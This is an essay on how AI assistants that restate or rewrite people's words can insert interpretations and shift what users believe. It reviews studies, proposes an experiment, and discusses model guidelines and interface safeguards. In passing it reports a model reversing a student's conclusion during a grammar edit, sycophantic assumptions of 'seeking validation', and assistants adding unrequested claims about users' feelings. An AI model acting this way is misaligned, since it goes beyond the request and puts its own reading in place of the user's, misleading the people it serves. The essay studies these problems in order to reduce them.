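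Most people didn't notice their attitudes changing. About three-quarters of those who got suggestions in the Cornell experiments called them "reasonable and balanced", and a warning like those chatbots display made little difference. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on how people work with such tools. Suggestions arrive while writers are still deciding what to think. Writers then organise their ideas around the framing on the screen, even if they type something else. The study's design can't prove that this causes the change in attitudes.

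If this explanation is right, a restatement should have less influence than autocomplete, because it comes after the person has written down what they think. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the "seed" of the idea is his. That is probably sensible, although Zindulka and colleagues' results suggest that a week later he might no longer be sure whether the idea came from him or the AI.

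The autocomplete studies are the best evidence that an assistant's words can change what people think, because the researchers assigned the assistant at random. But the studies measured opinions on public questions in a survey straight after the task, and the assistant was designed to push one side. They didn't test whether people later used the assistant's phrases. The effect may also be weaker when users talk about someone they know well, such as a brother, because most people have thought much more about him than about standardised tests.

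### A retelling one week later

None of these studies had people describe their own experience again after a delay, so none directly tests whether people take over the assistant's wording. There are only hints from counselling, such as the client who spoke of her "negative self-image" after an assertiveness course. Randomly assigning people to different restatements could provide better evidence.

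Participants would write about a current problem in their lives, and a model would produce three versions of each account. For the message about Mum, the versions might look like this.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | "You're tired of organising everything for your mum. Your brother helps sometimes, he's got the kids. You might be overreacting. You don't want to stop, you just want to be asked how you are." |
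| Light | "Organising everything for your mum has worn you out. Your brother does help sometimes, though he has children to look after, and you may be overreacting. You'd like to carry on, but you want someone to ask how you are." |
| Interpretive | The light version, followed by "Underneath, you resent your brother, and you need boundaries." |

The interpretive version would contain everything in the light version plus one added sentence, so that any difference between the two groups comes from that sentence and not from something the model left out. Each participant would see only one version. A week later, an interviewer who didn't know which version they had seen would ask them to retell the story aloud, without access to the earlier texts.

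Coders would then give each retelling two scores. The wording score is the share of the restatement's new content words that appear in the retelling. The added sentence has four such words, "underneath", "resent", "need" and "boundaries". The claim score is the share of the restatement's added claims that appear in the retelling. Here, those claims are that the user resents the brother and that they need boundaries.

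Suppose one participant says, "I've started to resent my brother, and I need boundaries." This scores 3/4 for wording and 2/2 for claims. Another says, "I'm angry that he never lifts a finger, so I'm going to do less." This scores 0/4 for wording, but a coder could reasonably give it 2/2 for claims. A third says, "I'm worn out and I need a holiday," which scores 1/4 for wording, but only because it contains the common word "need." Counting words alone would miss the second participant, who may have taken over the most from the assistant.

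Some people would say that they resent their brother even if the assistant hadn't suggested it. Coders should therefore check every retelling for claims added in the interpretive version written for that person, including retellings by people who never saw that version. If 30% of those who read the interpretive version later made at least one of the added claims, compared with 10% of those who read the verbatim version, reading the interpretive version accounts for the extra 20 percentage points.

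The size of the study depends on the gap that the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. For 30% and 10% this gives 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or 59 per group and 177 in all, which is slightly fewer than took part in the study of memory for ideas. If the shares were 20% and 10%, each group would need 196.

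The experiment should also establish whether an adopted claim was true. A participant who talks about resentment a week later may have picked up a false idea or recognised a real feeling. Before showing any restatement, the researchers could ask an open question, such as how the participant feels about each person in the story. They shouldn't ask, "Do you resent your brother?", because that could suggest resentment to participants in all three groups.

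Questions about noticing and ownership cause a similar problem. Asking people to mark everything they didn't say makes them read more carefully than they would in an ordinary chat, and might prevent the adoption that the study is meant to measure. The researchers could ask a random half of each group these questions. After the retelling, they could show each participant the phrases that person had used and ask where each came from. Someone who uses "resent" and is sure they thought of it has adopted it more fully than someone who says, "The chatbot put it like that, and I think it's right."

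Asking only half of the participants to mark the text would also test the most obvious safeguard, which is letting users correct a restatement. If people who crossed out "resent" used it a week later as often as people who weren't asked to mark the text, this safeguard would do little to protect users.

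## Deciding when to keep the words and when to infer intent

A user who shares a message about Mum and writes "make this sound better, I'm sending it to my brother" probably wants smoother sentences and no new accusations, although they asked for neither. An assistant would be of little use if it couldn't infer this from the request. Changing "tired" to "resentful", however, is an inference about the person. An assistant can freely infer what kind of edit the user wants while making few inferences about the people involved.

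### The case for inferring intent

People write loosely, especially when they're upset, so a literal reading often misses what they mean. The model turned the post about melting ice into a sincere climate warning because it missed the writer's sarcasm. Restating "he's got the kids" as a bare fact about the brother would lose the excuse the user was making for him.

A guess can also supply a word the person was looking for, as it did with "beneficial" for one of Yang and colleagues' participants. Even a wrong guess gives people something to correct. If the assistant says "You resent your brother" and the user answers "It isn't him, it's that nobody asks," the user has explained the problem better than in the original message.

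People often find a model's guesses about them accurate. Researchers built a tool for *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* that drew inferences from people's exported ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They judged 77.2% accurate, and their comfort averaged about 4 out of 5. One participant compared the tool to a journal because it revealed patterns they hadn't seen in their own chat logs.

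The 77.2% isn't a general accuracy rate, because participants picked about half of the inferences because they stood out, and the tool picked the rest because they were sensitive. Some inferences may also be hard to disagree with. The researchers illustrate their tool with "May feel work pressure while sick", which is true of most people with a job.

### The case for keeping the words

Speakers have evidence about their own lives that nobody else has. The user who is tired of organising everything for Mum could be wrong about why, but they have known their brother for decades, while the assistant has read only four sentences. If the user and the assistant disagree and nobody can check who is right, the user's version is the better choice for a text written on their behalf.

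Hesitation is part of what people mean. A user who writes "I might be overreacting" to their brother shows that they are willing to hear another side. He would probably respond more defensively if the message left that out.

Users may also benefit from finding the words themselves. Someone who has to choose between "tired", "hurt" and "angry" may discover which is true, and an assistant that immediately offers "resentful" can stop them from looking further. The evidence for this is thin. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared AI comments attached to particular passages with a chat that rewrites text. One participant said that getting suggestions a little at a time made them "actually think about changes" they wanted. But they were talking about revising a document, which may be quite different from working out how one feels about a brother.

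Accurate guesses can be unwelcome too. Of the 18 ChatGPT users, 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They rated 15 of the 215 inferences as accurate but uncomfortable, and another 22 as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One woman read an inference about how she had persevered while caring for someone and taking demanding courses. She said it brought back memories of those struggles, which she hadn't expected to see. Another participant complained that the tool had treated a single request as a habit, and wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time."

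### How sure an assistant should be

The arguments for inference are strongest when the user is there to answer, and the arguments for keeping the words are strongest when the restatement will be used without them. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a correct guess gains b, a wrong guess costs c, and keeping the user's words gains and costs nothing. If the guess has probability p of being correct, it pays on average when

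p > c / (b + c).

In a chat where the user can easily object, a wrong guess about what they meant might do about as much harm as a correct one does good, so the assistant should guess if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In a stored note, a wrong guess might do nine times as much harm, so the threshold rises to 90%. An assistant that is right 77% of the time should then guess in the chat and keep the user's words in the note.

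The assistant can also ask. If a question costs the user a in time and annoyance and always gets the right answer, asking beats guessing when

a < (1 − p)(b + c).

With p at 0.77 and b at 1, the limit is 0.46 in the chat and 2.3 for the note. If the trouble of asking is 0.5, a question is slightly too much trouble in the chat but well worth asking before storing a note. These values are invented, and in practice c depends heavily on whether the user will notice a mistake. People check restatements so lightly that c is probably higher than it looks, even in a chat.

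### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models increasingly need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values.

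*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects both following instructions only literally, which fails people in situations they didn't anticipate, and having a model that "privately decides" what they really want, which puts its judgment in place of theirs. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

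An assistant asked to polish an angry email can ask whether the user wants to send it in that tone, but it shouldn't quietly return a calm one. It also shouldn't restate a user's words as "You resent your brother" when the user hasn't said that, even if they might after some thought.

The new Spec also covers how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want. According to Mowshowitz's summary, models shouldn't overgeneralise from this context or let it override the details of a request, and should use it silently or naturally where possible. Silent use is sensible when an assistant remembers that someone is vegetarian and suggests recipes. It is riskier when the assistant restates what a user said, because the user can't object to a stored note about resentment if they don't know it influenced the wording.

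In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. When announcing it, Anthropic said it generally prefers broad principles to specific rules because models can apply rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. If a user asks Claude to correct a story's grammar, Claude would be too literal if it didn't mention that a character's name changes halfway through, and too liberal if it gave that character a motive. The Claude model that reversed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars during a grammar edit was far too liberal.

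Both principles rule out the extremes but leave a lot of room between them. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A difficult case for restating would be a user who describes a dreadful week of caring for a parent and writes "I'm fine" three times. "You're fine" leaves out how hard the week was, and "You're not fine" contradicts the user. "You say you're fine, and it sounds like a hard week" keeps the user's claim and lets them explain the tension.

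The guidance also does not guarantee what a model will do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Asking a clarifying question

Asking the user a question leaves the decision with them, but it can also make them check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chat assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers prepared the assistant's answers in advance, and two of the three answers each person received broke one of the stated requirements. For example, someone who preferred to install the lock themselves got a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive, though the deadline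 was one week.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty answers, but not noticeably worse at telling them apart. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Some of the extra acceptance was justified because the answers fitted people's preferences better. Requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% to 11%.

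Participants accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. People may also look less closely at a paragraph that visibly follows their own choice, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Suppose an assistant asks a user, "Who should be asking how you are?" The user replies, "Anyone, really," and the assistant writes, "You resent that nobody asks how you are." The user may notice that "nobody" is right and overlook "resent". People know their own families much better than the requirements of an imaginary lock purchase, so they might catch more of these mistakes, but the experiment didn't involve restatements.

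Clarifying questions seem best suited to real ambiguities, such as whether "a relative" and "my friend" are the same person. They should be open so that they don't suggest an answer.

### Showing the assistant's assumptions

An assistant could instead show users what it has assumed about them. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to write down their guesses about a user before replying. One message came from someone who "felt left out" when a friend didn't invite them to her wedding. Llama 3.3 gave a probability of 0.5 that the user was hurt and wanted validation, 0.3 that they were confused and wanted an explanation, and 0.2 that they were angry and wanted empathy. Each guess would lead to a different restatement, and a user who saw all three could say, for example, that they weren't angry.

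"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' guesses across several collections of questions about personal conflicts and advice. Cheng and colleagues then tested whether people want validation from AI. They asked one group what kind of support the writer of a question was seeking from other people, and another group what they would expect if they put the same question to an AI system. The table shows how often each group chose emotional support or reassurance over information.

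| Questions | Asked of people | Asked of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 48 statements that hint at a wish for validation | 94% | 58% |
| 50 forum posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong | 68% | 54% |

Differences in wording could explain part of the gap, because one group was asked what someone else was seeking and the other was asked what they themselves would expect. But in a further task with closer wording, people again expected more information and practical help from AI. The models' scores for validation-seeking averaged above 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both sets of questions.

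More than half of the answers about AI still chose comfort or reassurance, so an assistant that assumed everyone wanted information would be wrong about these questions more often than right. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that people's stated expectations may differ from what they would prefer.

A model's assumptions about the user seem to affect its replies. Cheng and colleagues trained simple programs, called linear probes, to predict an assumption's score from a model's internal activity. Each probe identifies a direction in that activity, which the researchers could strengthen or weaken while the model wrote. Weakening the direction for the assumption that the user wanted emotional support made replies less validating. This doesn't prove that the assumption itself caused the change, because the direction may also capture related features of the language.

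The researchers never showed the assumptions to users, and they call users' reactions an open question. Displaying assumptions could also make replies more sycophantic, as sometimes happened when models scored their assumptions before replying. A company that adds such a display should check whether the restatements get worse.

The closest tests involve other kinds of display. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes Hippo, a tool that shows a model's reasoning as a tree users can edit and asks them for clarification along the way. Users reported being significantly more aware of the model's assumptions than with an ordinary interface, though that doesn't mean they caught more of the wrong ones. The 18 ChatGPT users saw guesses about themselves, and some wanted to correct them, but those guesses came from their whole history and didn't accompany a restatement.

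### Showing what has changed

Tracked changes suit edits because most of the text stays the same. They reveal small losses, such as a missing "perhaps", that are easy to overlook in a clean copy. They are much less useful for a summary or a heavy rewrite, where nearly everything is marked.

People don't always read the changes they are shown. *TreeWriter* (2026) tested an AI tool for writing long documents. The tool highlighted its edits and asked for confirmation before applying them. One participant said the highlighting reduced the time and effort of editing, but many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study made so few edits, and such small ones, that the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

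Smaller edits may help more than better highlighting. *AnchoredAI* compared rewriting through chat with rewriting through comments attached to a passage. The chat often changed surrounding text that didn't need it, while the comments limited revisions to the passage. Writers also felt more control and ownership with the comments. One complained that the chat "just did a mass edit" and that they didn't know what was going on.

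A stronger sense of ownership doesn't necessarily mean that a text is more faithful to what the user meant. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), matching suggestions to the writer's style increased writers' sense of ownership and raised the share of AI text they adopted by about five percentage points. Users could more easily accept a false motive when a suggestion sounds like them than when it sounds stiff.

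For summaries and notes, the assistant can keep the original beside the new version so that a later reader can check whether "resent" was the user's word. The original should be visible without a click. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, people who got no questions opened the source documents for only 46% of answers. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that had to be checked against the sources.

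Showing people the original is a weak safeguard. Participants in the main experiment could see the requirements next to the chat, but those who were asked no questions still accepted 39% of the faulty answers.

### Quoting, marking guesses and offering versions

An assistant can quote before it interprets: "You wrote that you 'just want to be asked how I am'. Is that about your brother, or people in general?" This makes it clear which words are the user's. Frequent quoting sounds mechanical, though, and the choice of quote can still shift the emphasis. For example, quoting "My brother helps sometimes" would be accurate but would turn the conversation towards the brother.

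An assistant can also mark an addition as a guess, as counsellors can, by saying "I wonder if some of this is resentment, though you haven't said so." This could still plant the idea, and a week later the user may not remember who suggested it. If an assistant marks every sentence as a guess, users will presumably stop noticing.

By offering several versions, an assistant can show that its reading is only one possibility, and some of Yang and colleagues' participants wanted such a choice. The versions have to differ in what they claim. If a formal, a friendly and a brief draft all mention resentment, the user has no choice about whether to mention it. One version should always keep the user's words.

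No experiments seem to have tested whether these three options make restatements of people's own accounts more faithful, or make people less likely to adopt an added claim. There is some evidence on tracked changes, clarifying questions and visible originals, but it comes from other tasks and concerns how people review texts and answers. Researchers could test any of these options by adding a group to the one-week retelling experiment, such as one that sees the interpretive version with the guess marked or with the original beside it.

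### Defaults for four common cases

The defaults below depend mainly on who will rely on the restatement and whether the speaker will see it first. An explicit request overrides them. For example, if someone asks for a more hopeful account of a bad week, the assistant should write one and keep the original.

An assistant can infer more in a work email than in the other cases, since the writer usually wants help with tone and can read the result before sending it. It has the least room to infer in a clinical note, because clinicians who never met the patient may act on the note. Clinicians still have to record their own interpretations, but they can do so under their own names and leave the patient's account unchanged.

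| Case | Default | Check to run | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar edit | Keep the wording and correct only errors | Go through the tracked changes and name the error that each one corrects | A change corrects no error, or a "not" or "perhaps" has gone |
| Work email | Infer the purpose and tone, but keep the facts, promises and degree of certainty | Compare every request, promise, date and hedge with the draft | The recipient could hold the writer to something they never wrote |
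| Account of distress | Use the person's own words for feelings and motives, and mark any guess as a guess | Search the conversation for who first named each feeling or motive | The assistant repeats a guess after the person has corrected it |
| Clinical note | Record what the patient said, quote the phrases that carry their view, and label the clinician's interpretation | Check each finding, denial and treatment against the recording, then list the patient's points and look for each one in the note | The note records an examination that nobody did, or a denial that the patient never made |
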